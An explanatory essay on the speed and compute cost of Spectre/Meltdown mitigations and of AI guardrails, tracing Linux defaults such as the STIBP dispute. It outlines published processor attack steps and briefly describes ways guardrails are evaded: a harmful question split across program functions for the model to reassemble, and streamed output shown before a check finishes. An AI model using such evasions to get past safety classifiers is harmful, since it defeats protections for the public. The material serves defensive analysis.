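# What happens to AI guardrails when they cost speed and computing power: the record of processor side-channel mitigations

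## Processor side channels, AI guardrails and the cost of protection

Spectre and Meltdown are two attacks on computer processors that researchers made public in January 2018. Each lets an attacker learn secrets, such as passwords or encryption keys, from memory the attacker has no right to read. Both work through a side channel, which reveals secret data through a by-product of computation, such as timing. Both also exploit techniques that processor makers had adopted to gain speed, so the mitigations (changes in hardware or software that block or weaken such attacks) tend to lose some of that speed. Chip makers, operating-system developers, cloud companies and ordinary computer owners have therefore had to decide how much speed to give up for protection.

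Companies that run AI language models now face a similar decision. Many use guardrails, checks that run while a model is in use and can block, alter or flag its inputs or outputs. A guardrail takes computing power and sometimes makes the user wait, and most of what it inspects is harmless. The processor record covers almost nine years, long enough to show what people do, after the first alarm has passed, with a protection that slows their computers.

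### Speculative execution

A processor can carry out an instruction much faster than it can fetch a value from main memory. To shorten the wait, it keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store on the chip. When a value is missing from the cache, fetching it can take several hundred clock cycles (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018, *Spectre Attacks*). Programs also contain many branches, where the next step depends on a value that may not have arrived yet.

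In speculative execution, the processor guesses which way the branch will go, based on how earlier branches went, instead of idling. It saves a checkpoint and runs ahead along the guessed path. A correct guess avoids the whole wait. If the guess is wrong, the processor restores the checkpoint and discards the results, losing little compared with idling. On one laptop that Kocher and colleagues tested, the processor could run at least 188 simple instructions before it discovered a wrong guess.

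After a wrong guess, the processor restores its registers, which hold the values it is working on, but anything it fetched into the cache during the guess stays there. Designers had assumed this was harmless because the cache's contents affect only how long a program takes, not its result.

### A Spectre attack

Suppose a program holds a list of 16 public values and, elsewhere in its memory, a secret byte. A byte is a number from 0 to 255; let this one be 84. Outsiders may ask for item *x* of the list. The program first checks that *x* is in range, then uses the value it finds to look up an entry in a second, larger table. A request for item 5,000 should get nowhere. The attack goes like this:

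1. The attacker sends a run of valid requests, and the processor's branch predictor comes to expect that the range check will pass.
2. The attacker clears the second table, and the number that records the list's length, out of the cache.
3. The attacker sends an out-of-range *x*, chosen so that "item *x*" lands on the secret byte. The processor needs the list's length to do the check and has to wait for it. It guesses that the check will pass.
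4. Running ahead, it reads the secret, 84, and fetches entry 84 of the second table into the cache.
5. The length arrives. The processor finds its mistake and rewinds, but entry 84 stays in the cache.
6. The attacker reads all 256 possible entries of the table and times each read. Entry 84 comes back quickly and the rest come back slowly, so the secret is 84.

Repeating this for other addresses reveals other bytes. Unoptimised code read about 10 kilobytes a second on the same laptop. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome browser process running it. They found the weakness in Intel and AMD chips and in ARM-based phone chips.

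Another version of the attack targets jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs. The attacker trains the predictor so that the victim briefly executes a fragment of its own code that the attacker chose. On Intel chips, one thread could mistrain the predictor for another thread on the same core. That casts doubt on the safety of simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two threads on one core at once and which Intel sells as Hyper-Threading.

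### A Meltdown attack

The kernel, the core of an operating system, can reach all of a machine's memory. Before 2018, operating systems placed the kernel's memory inside the address space of every ordinary program and relied on a permission bit to keep the program out. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains that they did this for performance. Programs constantly call on the kernel, to open a file or send a message, and the switch is quick when the kernel's memory is already in the program's address space.

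The permission bit turned out to be a weak fence. Modern processors start an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions have not finished; engineers call this out-of-order execution, and speculation past a branch is one case of it. On the Intel chips that Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, attacked, the processor could fetch forbidden data and compute with it before the permission check took effect. Their attack has three steps:

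1. The attacker's program asks for a byte at a kernel address. The processor will raise an error for this, but it fetches the byte first.
2. Before the error takes effect, the next instructions have already run. They multiply the byte by 4,096 and read from that position in an array of the attacker's own, which is 256 memory pages long. If the byte is 84, part of page 84 enters the cache.
3. The processor raises the error and throws the byte away. The attacker's program catches the error and times a read from each of the 256 pages. The fast page gives the value of the byte.

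Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second, with an error rate of 0.02%, and recovered passwords stored in the Firefox browser. The attack is faster when the kernel's data is already in the cache, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) notes that it can extract uncached data too. The attack also worked across containers, the lightweight partitions that some cheap hosting companies use to separate customers who share a physical machine. Lipp and colleagues could not make it work on AMD or ARM chips.

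In a Spectre attack, the victim's own code usually reads the secret while the processor is acting on a wrong guess. In Meltdown, the attacker's code reads the secret directly across the barrier. This difference affects the repairs, because engineers can rebuild a barrier in one place, but exploitable branches may be anywhere in a program.

### Why the repairs cost speed

Lipp and colleagues considered switching off out-of-order execution and judged that the performance loss would be devastating. Making the processor finish each permission check before fetching data would slow every read from memory, and nobody could rebuild the chips already in use.

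Software developers removed a different optimisation, the shared address space. A patch named KAISER, which became kernel page-table isolation (KPTI) in Linux, takes nearly all of the kernel out of each program's address space, leaving almost no kernel memory for a Meltdown attack to read. The processor then has to switch page tables, its maps of memory, each time a program enters or leaves the kernel, which slows programs that call the kernel constantly but has little effect on the rest. According to *Fallout* (2019), all the major operating systems adopted repairs based on KAISER despite the prospect of significant slowdowns.

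Spectre is harder to block. Certain instructions stop the processor from running ahead, or speculating, until earlier work is complete. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, could insert one after every branch, but Kocher and colleagues warned that this would severely degrade performance. Protecting only the security-critical routines this way would leave gaps, because the attack can use any code in the same process. A change to microcode, the low-level code inside a processor that its maker can update after sale, might disable speculation altogether, but this would also greatly slow the processor. The researchers regarded all such measures as stop-gaps and traced the problem to "a longstanding focus in the technology industry on maximizing performance".

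A fix built into new chips might slow them down much less. Lipp and colleagues proposed a fixed split between kernel and program addresses, which would let the processor identify a forbidden address immediately, and they expected the slowdown to be minimal. The change would not have protected computers already in use.

The usual measure of all these costs is overhead:

overhead = (time with protection − time without protection) ÷ time without protection

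A job that takes 100 seconds unprotected and 108 seconds protected has an overhead of 8%. Overhead differs from lost throughput. A machine with 25% overhead takes 1.25 times as long on each job, so it completes 20% fewer jobs an hour.

### Where an AI guardrail sits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases in serving a request, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each back in to generate the next. Users notice the time to the first token and the time between tokens; about six tokens a second matches normal reading speed. Operators also watch capacity, the number of requests per second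 their hardware can sustain while keeping delays acceptable.

A guardrail can check the prompt before the model sees it, so that refusing a request uses none of the model's computation. A software library from OpenAI also lets developers run a prompt check in parallel with the model, which saves time but wastes computation if the check rejects the prompt. In both cases, the prompt alone may not reveal the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, some paragraphs in, into a synthesis route.

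A check that runs after the model has finished its answer has the most information, because it covers the full text. But most chat services stream their answers, showing tokens as the model produces them, so the user may have read any harmful part before the check finishes. The operator can hold the answer back until the check is done, but then the user sees nothing while waiting.

The third place is during the output. The guard that Lenin and colleagues built scores every token and lets the operator cut the stream as soon as harm appears. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict, so they check whole sentences. A buffer holds each sentence until it passes, while the model writes the next one. Cunningham and colleagues use a classifier that reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it, so it can judge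 each passage in context. They also use probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text.

Operators can combine these positions. Lenin and colleagues, who work for a company that makes guard models, say that most production systems have guards both before and after the model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* also lists checks on the documents a model retrieves, the course of a conversation and the model's use of outside tools, though checks on input and output remain the most common.

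Whether a check blocks matters more to the user than its position. A blocking check holds back output until it has finished, while an asynchronous check runs alongside or after the output and can only react late. OpenAI's library blocks by default. A developer can change this with one parameter, but OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that offending text may then appear briefly before a guardrail catches it.

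### Latency and compute

Latency is the delay a user experiences, and compute is the total computation the operator has to provide. A guardrail can add a lot to either one while adding very little to the other.

Take an answer of 16 sentences, each of which the model needs half a second to write, for a total of 8 seconds. A guard model on similar hardware needs 0.04 seconds to check a sentence, or 0.64 seconds for all of them. If the model stops and waits for every check, the answer takes 8.64 seconds, a latency overhead of 8%. Now let the guard run on its own chip and check each sentence while the model writes the next. Only the final check adds to the total, which comes to 8.04 seconds, an overhead of 0.5%. The compute overhead is 8% in both cases. (If the guard holds each sentence until it passes, the first words also reach the screen later, after 0.54 seconds instead of almost at once.)

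For guards that check every token, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time the guard takes to decide by the time the model takes to produce a token. If this ratio is below 1, the guard decides before the next token would be sent, but if it is above 1, either the user waits or the check falls behind.

The distinction largely disappears on a processor, because a mitigation such as KPTI does its extra work on the same core, in line with the program. An AI operator has more room to hide the delay by buying more hardware, so the user may notice nothing even though the operator's costs rise.

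### Will a costly protection stay on?

These protections use time or computing power on every operation. They are rarely needed, and when they stop an attack, usually nobody notices. The benefit often goes to someone other than the owner, such as a neighbouring tenant whose keys stay secret, or the public when a guardrail stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon. Whether such protections stay on should depend heavily on the default setting (on for opt-out, off for opt-in), because many owners never choose one. Guardrails can also block harmless requests, and measures of overhead don't count these false refusals.

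Security researchers had a rule of thumb about this well before Spectre. In 2013 Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK*, reviewed some thirty years of defences against memory corruption, the class of bug that lets an attacker overwrite parts of a running program. They concluded that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption, and noted that some people put the limit at 5%. A selection of their figures:

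| Defence | Average overhead | Maximum overhead | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking data memory as non-executable | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies (a secret value that reveals an overwrite) | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack (a second copy of return addresses) | 5% | 12% | No |
| Full randomisation of memory addresses on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity (restricting where a program may jump) | 16% | 45% | No |
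| SoftBound (bounds checks on every pointer) | 67% | 150% | No |

The 10% limit on overhead is less well supported than its fame suggests. Every protection in use had an average overhead of about zero, so the same evidence would support a limit of 5% or lower. Each tool's own developers measured its overhead, on different machines and programs. Szekeres and colleagues also blamed incompatibility with existing software for the failure of several protections to be adopted, including control-flow integrity. Their best evidence that overhead alone can limit adoption is address randomisation. Most Linux distributions randomised the addresses of shared libraries, where this added almost no overhead, but left the main program at a fixed address.

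The rule also concerns defences that nobody was yet obliged to run. The Meltdown repair quickly went onto machines worldwide because researchers had shown that the attack worked, and the machines' owners then had to decide whether to keep it. By 2019 Intel was selling chips with built-in resistance to Meltdown, and *Fallout* examines whether their owners could safely turn the software repair off. AI guardrails have already reached something like the older threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to compute, and that this and its refusal rate limited how widely the company could deploy it.

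## What the processor mitigations cost, and why

Most of the mitigations make the processor do extra work each time it crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a program and the kernel. The extra work usually takes less than a microsecond, but one program may cross the boundary ten times a second and another a million times. The same mitigation can therefore be unnoticeable on one machine and severely slow another, which is the main reason no single figure describes the slowdown from Spectre mitigations.

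### What each mitigation does

A program enters the kernel by making a system call, for instance to read a file. KPTI, the Meltdown repair, adds two page-table switches to each call. A small piece of kernel code that is still included in the program's page table loads the kernel's full table on entry, and the kernel reloads the program's table before it returns. In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) timed the main mitigations on five Intel and three AMD processors. On an Intel Broadwell server chip from 2014, each page-table switch took 206 clock cycles, compared with 49 for the instruction that enters the kernel.

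KPTI also slows programs indirectly. The processor keeps recently used address translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), and switching page tables normally empties it. The processor then has to look up the translations again, which takes extra memory accesses. Many processors have a feature called PCID that labels each translation with the process it belongs to, so most translations can stay in the TLB after a switch. Linux began using PCID in version 4.14, shortly before the Meltdown disclosure.

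In Spectre variant 2, an attacker trains the processor to mispredict where a jump will land. Intel first responded with IBRS, a restriction that stops less privileged code from steering the kernel's predictions. The kernel must turn it on at every entry by writing to a special register. Behrens found that on older Intel chips, IBRS disabled the prediction of such jumps altogether, in ordinary programs as well as in the kernel. The German IT company T-Systems timed a trivial system call with and without the patches and described the effect of IBRS as "dramatic". Operating systems mostly chose retpoline instead, a way of compiling jumps so that the processor cannot act on a poisoned prediction. Newer Intel chips have an enhanced version of IBRS that the kernel turns on once, at startup. With this version, Behrens still measured about 210 extra cycles on one in every 8 to 20 kernel entries,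 an average of 10 to 26 cycles per entry.

The restriction protects the kernel, but one program can still mistrain the predictor for the program that runs next. Linux therefore uses a barrier, IBPB, that clears the predictor's stored jump destinations when the processor switches between processes. The barrier took 5,573 cycles on the Broadwell chip and 7,370 on AMD's first Zen chip, but only about 800 on the newest Intel server chip and the newest AMD chip in the study. Switches between processes are usually much rarer than system calls, so even a slow barrier may add little to total running time.

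Other attacks read data left behind inside the processor core. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) reads from small internal buffers, and the repair clears them every time the kernel returns to a program. Clearing them took 458 to 610 cycles on the three vulnerable chips that Behrens timed. L1 terminal fault (L1TF) can expose anything in the L1 cache, the core's fastest cache. Ordinary programs are easy to protect against it with almost no slowdown, but a malicious virtual machine can set up its own page tables to carry out the attack. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, therefore empties the L1 cache before running one, and the virtual machine has to fetch its data again.

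None of this clearing stops an attacker running at the same time on the core's other thread, because the two threads share the same buffers. The remedy for MDS is to turn SMT off. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022), a Linux Plumbers Conference talk, described complete protection against L1TF, MDS and related attacks as frequent flushing combined with halting the sibling core, and called the overhead unacceptable in realistic conditions. Linux leaves SMT on by default even on vulnerable chips. According to Behrens, its developers accepted the risk because of the performance difference.

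When SMT is turned off, a machine loses the extra work its second threads were doing, even if its programs rarely call the kernel. If two threads sharing a core do 25% more work than one thread alone, turning SMT off reduces throughput by a fifth, though a program that never kept the second thread busy doesn't slow down.

### A model of the cost

For the mitigations that act at a boundary, a short formula gives a fair estimate:

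overhead ≈ crossings per second × added cycles per crossing ÷ clock rate

The overhead grows with how often a program crosses into the kernel. If a mitigation adds 500 cycles to each crossing, about as many as clearing the MDS buffers takes, a program that crosses 50,000 times a second needs 25 million extra cycles for each second of its original work. On a 3 GHz core, which runs 3 billion cycles a second, that is an overhead of 0.8%. At 1,000,000 crossings a second, the program needs 500 million extra cycles, and the overhead is 17%.

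The crossing rate here is the rate per core on the unprotected machine. If a machine that already has the mitigation makes a million crossings a second, the mitigation uses 17% of the processor's time and leaves 83% for the original work. The overhead is then 17 ÷ 83, or about 20%.

A machine may need several mitigations at once. On the Broadwell chip, which runs at 2.4 GHz, each system call involves switching page tables twice and clearing the buffers once. Together these take 1,022 cycles by Behrens's timings.

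| System calls per second, per core | 500 added cycles at 3 GHz | 1,022 added cycles at 2.4 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 200,000 | 3.3% | 8.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 17% | 43% |

Intel's Ice Lake chips, from 2019 and 2021, need neither the page-table switch nor the buffer clearing, so they don't have this part of the overhead.

The added cycles vary, although they are a constant in the model. If a crossing empties the TLB or pushes data out of a cache, the program runs more slowly afterwards, especially if it was using a lot of memory.

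Some mitigations also act inside a program, so the slowdown they cause doesn't depend on the number of crossings. To block the original form of Spectre, which gets past a range check, Firefox's JavaScript engine precedes every array access with an instruction that sets an out-of-range index to zero. The instruction is quick, but the processor must now wait for the array's length before it can start fetching the element. Behrens put the slowdown at roughly 4% on a browser benchmark, and a similar check on object types added about 6%.

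Speculative store bypass, another attack from 2018, exploits a shortcut that processors use when reading recently written data. The mitigation turns off the shortcut, which slowed one of Behrens's test programs, a financial calculation that rarely calls the kernel, by as much as 34%. Linux applies the mitigation only to processes that enable it. Load value injection (LVI) is an attack that feeds false data to a victim's own instructions. Its repair can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait after every read from memory. According to Phoronix's *The Brutal Performance Impact From Mitigating The LVI Vulnerability*, developers have to enable this repair when they build their software, even for affected chips.

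### What people measured

Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, tested KPTI in the weeks after the disclosure. His test program made a fast system call in a loop, and he varied the amount of other work between calls to get rates from a few thousand calls a second to more than a million. He also varied how much memory the program touched, and ran each test with KPTI on and off. He reported overheads from 1% to over 800% in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (Gregg, 2018).

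*Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (The Register, 2018) reports an overhead of around 2% at 50,000 calls a second per processor. On a 3 GHz machine that would be 1,200 cycles per call, about three times what the two page-table switches take alone. The emptied TLB probably explains much of the difference. In the 800% case, which lacked PCID, the processor was looking up addresses during half its cycles, and the instructions it completed per cycle fell from 0.86 to 0.10.

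So the same patch could be cheap or ruinous depending on the setup. Gregg gives the example of a server that makes 5,000 calls a second per processor and keeps about 100 megabytes of data in frequent use. On the older kernels then common, KPTI cost it about 2.1%. With PCID, this fell to 0.5%. Larger memory pages, which need fewer translations, turned the loss into a gain of 3%. (Larger pages can speed up an unprotected machine too, so the mitigation had not become free.)

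Gregg also checked his curves against more realistic programs. For a MySQL database making 75,000 calls a second per processor, he predicted a loss of about 4% and measured 5%. For a stress test with 210,000 calls and 27,000 process switches a second, he predicted a loss of less than 12%, but the test lost 25%, again because of address lookups. He expected Netflix's servers to lose between 0.1% and 6%, and less than 2% after tuning.

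*The Meltdown/Spectre Saga*, by the monitoring company Datadog, reports that total processor use on its customers' servers rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point as the patches arrived in January 2018. That average covers both busy and idle machines, so it doesn't show how much the worst-affected servers slowed down. The effect can vary even within one database, depending on the storage engine. MariaDB's *MyISAM and KPTI* describes a heavy slowdown when the database scanned tables with its older MyISAM engine. With the newer Aria engine and a large enough cache, scanning 8,192 rows took 6.34 seconds without KPTI and 6.30 seconds with it. MyISAM slowed down more because it leaves the caching of rows to the operating system and so has to call the kernel far more often.

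Over longer periods, it is hard to separate the effects of the mitigations from those of other changes to the operating system. For *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019) wrote LEBench, a set of small tests of operations such as reading a file, starting a process and sending data. They ran it on 41 Linux versions released over seven years, all on one Intel machine with default settings. According to the abstract, which Harvard's *Section 2* reproduces for a class, *select*, which programs use to wait for data, took twice as long as it had two years earlier. Eleven changes explained most of the slowdowns.

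Spectre and Meltdown account for only part of the slowdown. Small Datum's *Linux syscall performance regressions explained* (2019) counts five security changes behind the decline that began with Linux 4.7. Two address Spectre and Meltdown, and the other three include extra checks on data copied between programs and the kernel. The Harvard notes attribute one of the worst slowdowns to a mistaken setting unrelated to security. In some earlier versions, it switched on needless bookkeeping that added 400 to 600 nanoseconds to every kernel crossing. On a 2.4 GHz processor this is 960 to 1,440 cycles, about as many as the Meltdown and MDS mitigations together add on Broadwell. Attributing the whole difference in speed between an old kernel and a new one to Spectre therefore overstates the effect of its mitigations.

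Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022), in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, avoided this problem by comparing each machine only with itself. They started from Linux's default mitigations and turned them off one after another, on eight chips from 2014 to 2021. At first the scores varied between identical runs by about as much as the effects they were looking for, so they repeated each test until the margin of error was small. The results, as Behrens gives them in the thesis:

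| Workload | Boundary it crosses | Overhead of the mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| LEBench | Program to kernel | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
| Octane 2, a JavaScript benchmark, in Firefox | Between scripts in a browser | 15–25%, old and new chips alike |
| LEBench inside a virtual machine | Virtual machine to hypervisor, seldom | Within 3% either way |
| Reading and writing files on an emulated disk | Virtual machine to hypervisor, often | Median under 2% |
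| Three computing-heavy programs | Almost none | Usually within 0.5% either way |

Performance on LEBench recovered because newer Intel chips no longer needed the mitigations with the highest overhead. The remaining mitigations had mostly not become faster, except for the barrier between processes. AMD's chips were never vulnerable to Meltdown or MDS, and their overhead on LEBench was small from the start.

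Browsers did not regain their lost speed, because no commercial high-performance processor had a hardware fix for the original Spectre attack or for speculative store bypass. But part of their overhead came from a software choice. Linux had been turning on the store-bypass mitigation for any program, including Firefox, that used a certain sandboxing feature, until a new version stopped doing so in January 2022. That change could make Firefox faster on every chip in the study.

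The near-zero results for virtual machines fit the crossing model. LEBench makes millions of system calls a second, but the emulated-disk test exited the virtual machine only tens of thousands of times a second. A cloud customer whose program stays inside its virtual machine may not notice the hypervisor's mitigations, but those in the customer's own kernel still slow the program.

### Newer flaws and the present trend

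For programs that call the kernel a lot, the slowdown from mitigations is shrinking with each generation of chips. On chips already in use, newly disclosed vulnerabilities keep increasing it, usually by a few percent. Phoronix's *Intel CPU Security Mitigation Costs From Haswell Through Panther Lake* (2026) compared more than a decade of Intel laptop chips with the mitigations on and off. According to daily.dev's summary, newer generations lost much less speed than older ones. Panther Lake, the newest, needs no software repair for Meltdown, MDS or L1TF. It still needs repairs for both original Spectre variants, speculative store bypass, and branch history injection (BHI), in which an attacker manipulates the record of recent branches that the predictor uses.

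A chip can become slower after someone buys it. Phoronix's *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* (2026) retested a chip that Intel launched in December 2023 and found it running at 93% of its original speed. Over the same period, other Intel and AMD hardware gained speed from better software. The BHI repair arrived after the launch and is one possible explanation, but other software also changed in the two years between the tests, so the 7% loss does not measure the repair's effect.

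In early 2022, Behrens was cautiously optimistic, because the attacks of the previous few years had added little overhead on new chips. Retbleed followed later that year and Inception in 2023. Both attack the way processors predict where a function will return to, and their fixes can be slow because they may use the predictor barrier far more often. The Linux kernel documentation describes configurations in which these fixes issue the barrier every time a virtual machine returns control to its host. By the crossing model, 50,000 barriers a second would add about 1% overhead on the newest AMD chip that Behrens timed and 12% on the oldest. Neither figure includes the time the predictor then needs to relearn the program's behavior.

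The attacks of 2025 broke hardware protections that had barely slowed programs. Enhanced IBRS keeps a program's predictions apart from the kernel's. Behrens had warned that this left a gap, since the kernel's own jumps could still mistrain one another. In May 2025 *Training Solo*, by the Dutch research group VUSec, showed how an attacker could use that gap to make the kernel train the predictor against itself, leaking up to 17 kilobytes a second on recent Intel chips. VUSec also found two hardware flaws that let one program or virtual machine attack another again. Intel responded with microcode updates and a new instruction that stops earlier branch history from affecting later predictions. Kernel developers moved vulnerable jumps to the upper half of a cache line, the block in which the processor fetches memory, where one of the flaws has no effect. Such repairs add a few instructions at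 particular points in the kernel, so how much they slow a program again depends on how often it reaches those points.

*Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025), which appeared the same month, found that Intel's predictors record the outcome of a branch slightly late. If a program enters the kernel before the outcome is recorded, the processor can tag the program's prediction with the kernel's privileges. The researchers used this flaw to read kernel memory on fully updated Linux systems across six generations of Intel chips.

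The overhead of fixing this flaw has been measured directly. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* quotes the researchers' figure of up to 2.7% for Intel's microcode repair on Alder Lake, a chip generation from 2021. Possible software alternatives add between 1.6% and 8.3%, depending on the chip. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) states that standard benchmarks stayed within normal run-to-run variation. These findings can both be right, because Rüegge and colleagues used UnixBench and lmbench, which test operating-system functions heavily, while a broader benchmark spends more of its time on other work. Behrens also found that scores on a single machine can vary by a couple of percent between runs, which is enough to hide an effect of this size unless the test is repeated many times.

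VMScape, an attack from September 2025, lets a malicious virtual machine steal data from the part of the hypervisor that runs as an ordinary program on the host. Issuing a barrier that clears the predictor whenever the virtual machine stops would block the attack. Linux issues the barrier less often, only before the first return to an ordinary host program after a virtual machine has run. The kernel handles many interruptions without returning to such a program, so these avoid the slowdown. Virtual machines with emulated disks and network cards slow down more, because each request to such a device may have to go through the host program. Linux Journal's *VMScape* gives an overhead of about 1% for light workloads and 5% or more for those with heavy input and output. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) suggests that alternatives to the full barrier may perform better on some processors.

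Researchers have continued to get past the defences in 2026. In August, two MIT researchers published Interrupt Injection, an attack that times a hardware interrupt to fall between the moment the processor cleans its predictor and the moment the kernel uses it. The Hacker News' *New Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026) reports that the attack read kernel memory on an AMD machine with every default mitigation for Spectre variant 2 switched on. It read only about 5 bytes a second, but that was enough to find and read the file of password hashes. AMD issued a fix, while Intel paid the researchers a bounty and left its defences as they were, according to Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*.

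That month the problem also turned up in RISC-V processors, a younger family based on an open design that many companies use to build their own chips. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) describes working attacks on models from two makers, covering all the major Spectre variants. The existing software defences do not carry over directly, so these chips may be at the start of the same series of repairs that has slowed Intel and AMD processors since 2018.

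In late September, VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a form of Spectre variant 2 that affects Intel, AMD and Arm chips. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that the attack targets just-in-time compilers, which turn a script into machine code while it runs, in browsers, other language software and the kernel. These compilers already insert the array and type checks that Behrens measured, and any further check in the code they generate would slow scripts further, even on web pages that rarely call the kernel.

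## How operating-system defaults changed

Because most computer owners keep the default settings, a few operating-system developers decide how much speed most machines lose to mitigations. Linux developers argue over these defaults on public mailing lists, where anyone can read their reasons. Microsoft publishes its settings but seldom explains them.

### The STIBP episode

The IBPB barrier clears the predictor only when the processor switches between programs, so it doesn't protect two programs from each other when SMT runs them on one core at the same time. Intel addressed this with a processor mode called single thread indirect branch predictors (STIBP), which is meant to stop one thread from influencing where the processor expects the other thread's jumps to land.

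Kernel developers added STIBP to Linux 4.20 in autumn 2018 and chose to keep it on all the time for every program (Corbet, 2018, *Taming STIBP*). They then copied the patch into four older stable series, in updates 4.19.2, 4.18.19, 4.14.81 and 4.9.137. These series mostly receive fixes, and people run them to avoid surprises.

The Linux hardware site Phoronix soon noticed that its Intel machines ran slower on the unfinished Linux 4.20. By repeatedly halving the list of new changes and retesting, it traced the slowdown to the STIBP patch. Phoronix's *Bisected* gives results for two high-end Intel desktop chips. Rodinia, a set of scientific programs, took 30% longer, and Java tests from the DaCapo suite took up to about 50% longer. Compiling code, rendering 3D scenes and running a PostgreSQL database also slowed down. A cheap Core i3 and an older Xeon were slower too, but AMD Threadripper was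 not. Phoronix's *The Spectre/Meltdown Performance Impact On Linux 4.20* reports an extreme case: a server with two Xeon chips dropped from first place to last on one benchmark.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over what goes into it, objected on 18 November. In *STIBP by default.. Revert?*, Torvalds (2018) complained that nobody discussing the patch had mentioned how much it would slow machines down. If some programs lost 50% of their performance, he argued, it would be better to turn SMT off altogether, as the people who cared most about security had already done. He wanted a default that "doesn't kill performance", with one warning and an option for anyone "crazy" enough to accept the loss. In a later message that Corbet quotes, he described STIBP as a "go really slow" mode because, on the chips of the time, it switched off the prediction of these jumps.

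Torvalds's 50% figure may overstate the loss. A test that takes 50% longer, as the worst DaCapo tests did, loses a third of its throughput. His comparison with SMT still holds for such programs if turning SMT off reduces throughput by about a fifth, as in the earlier example. STIBP would slow a program less than turning SMT off if the program keeps both threads busy but makes few of these jumps.

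Jiri Kosina, the developer at the Linux company SUSE who had written the patch, defended it the same day. Kosina (2018) wrote in *Re: STIBP by default.. Revert?* that his own benchmarks were too noisy to be conclusive and that the slowdowns he had heard reported in the press ranged from 3% to 20%. He thought the danger was practical, having seen demonstrations in which a script in one browser tab stole private data from another, although those tabs were not on sibling threads. He had submitted the patch because Intel had gone almost a year without offering either code or advice for people worried about this gap. He warned that simply removing the patch would leave them no remedy except turning SMT off, which could slow some workloads even more.

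Torvalds agreed to keep the code and asked only that the kernel stop enabling it unconditionally. It was "clearly way more expensive than people were told", Torvalds (2018) wrote. Molnar (2018), one of the maintainers of the code for Intel and AMD chips, called the missing figures an oversight and promised to require performance measurements in every future patch that enabled a mitigation. That rule covers the slowdown but not the security benefit, since nobody can measure in advance how many attacks a mitigation will stop. Corbet also reports that, according to the developer Arjan van de Ven, Intel and AMD both recommended against turning STIBP on by default, though Intel had apparently never published that advice.

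The maintainers removed the patch from three of the stable series, in updates 4.19.4, 4.14.83 and 4.9.140. The 4.18 series had reached the end of support, so anyone who stayed on its last versions kept the slowdown. For 4.20, the developer Thomas Gleixner assembled a replacement of 28 patches, an unusually invasive change so late in a release. Torvalds merged it on 1 December, 13 days after his complaint.

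Under the new default, STIBP applied only to programs that requested it through the *prctl* system call or ran in a sandbox built with *seccomp*, a Linux feature that lets a program give up most of its access to the kernel to limit the damage if an attacker takes it over. Phoronix's *Benchmarking The Work-In-Progress Spectre/STIBP Code* lists Chrome, Firefox, Docker and OpenSSH among the software that uses or can use seccomp. The kernel also left STIBP off when SMT was inactive or when the chip had enhanced IBRS, which made it redundant. Owners could restore the old behaviour with a startup option. Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* confirms that the lost speed came back.

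Developers of ordinary programs outside a sandbox now had to decide whether to request the protection. If they never learned of the new request, their users went without the protection unless whoever ran the machine turned it on for every program.

### Warnings and a single off switch

Torvalds wanted to treat STIBP the way Linux developers had treated L1TF three months earlier. They had left SMT on and had the kernel print a warning, even though hosts of untrusted virtual machines remained at risk. Kosina took their reasoning to be that only unusual users need strict isolation between virtual machines. He doubted that this reasoning applied to STIBP, because nearly everyone needs programs isolated from one another.

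By the spring of 2019, an owner who wanted to turn everything off on an Intel machine needed five separate kernel options, and other families of processor had their own. Josh Poimboeuf, a developer at Red Hat, proposed a single option to replace them. Most users, Poimboeuf (2019) wrote in *cpu/speculation: Add 'mitigations=' cmdline option*, wanted one of three arrangements, and each became a setting:

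| Setting | Mitigations | SMT on a vulnerable chip |
|---|---|---|
| mitigations=off | All optional ones off | On |
| mitigations=auto (the default) | On | On |
| mitigations=auto,nosmt | On | Off if a mitigation requires it |

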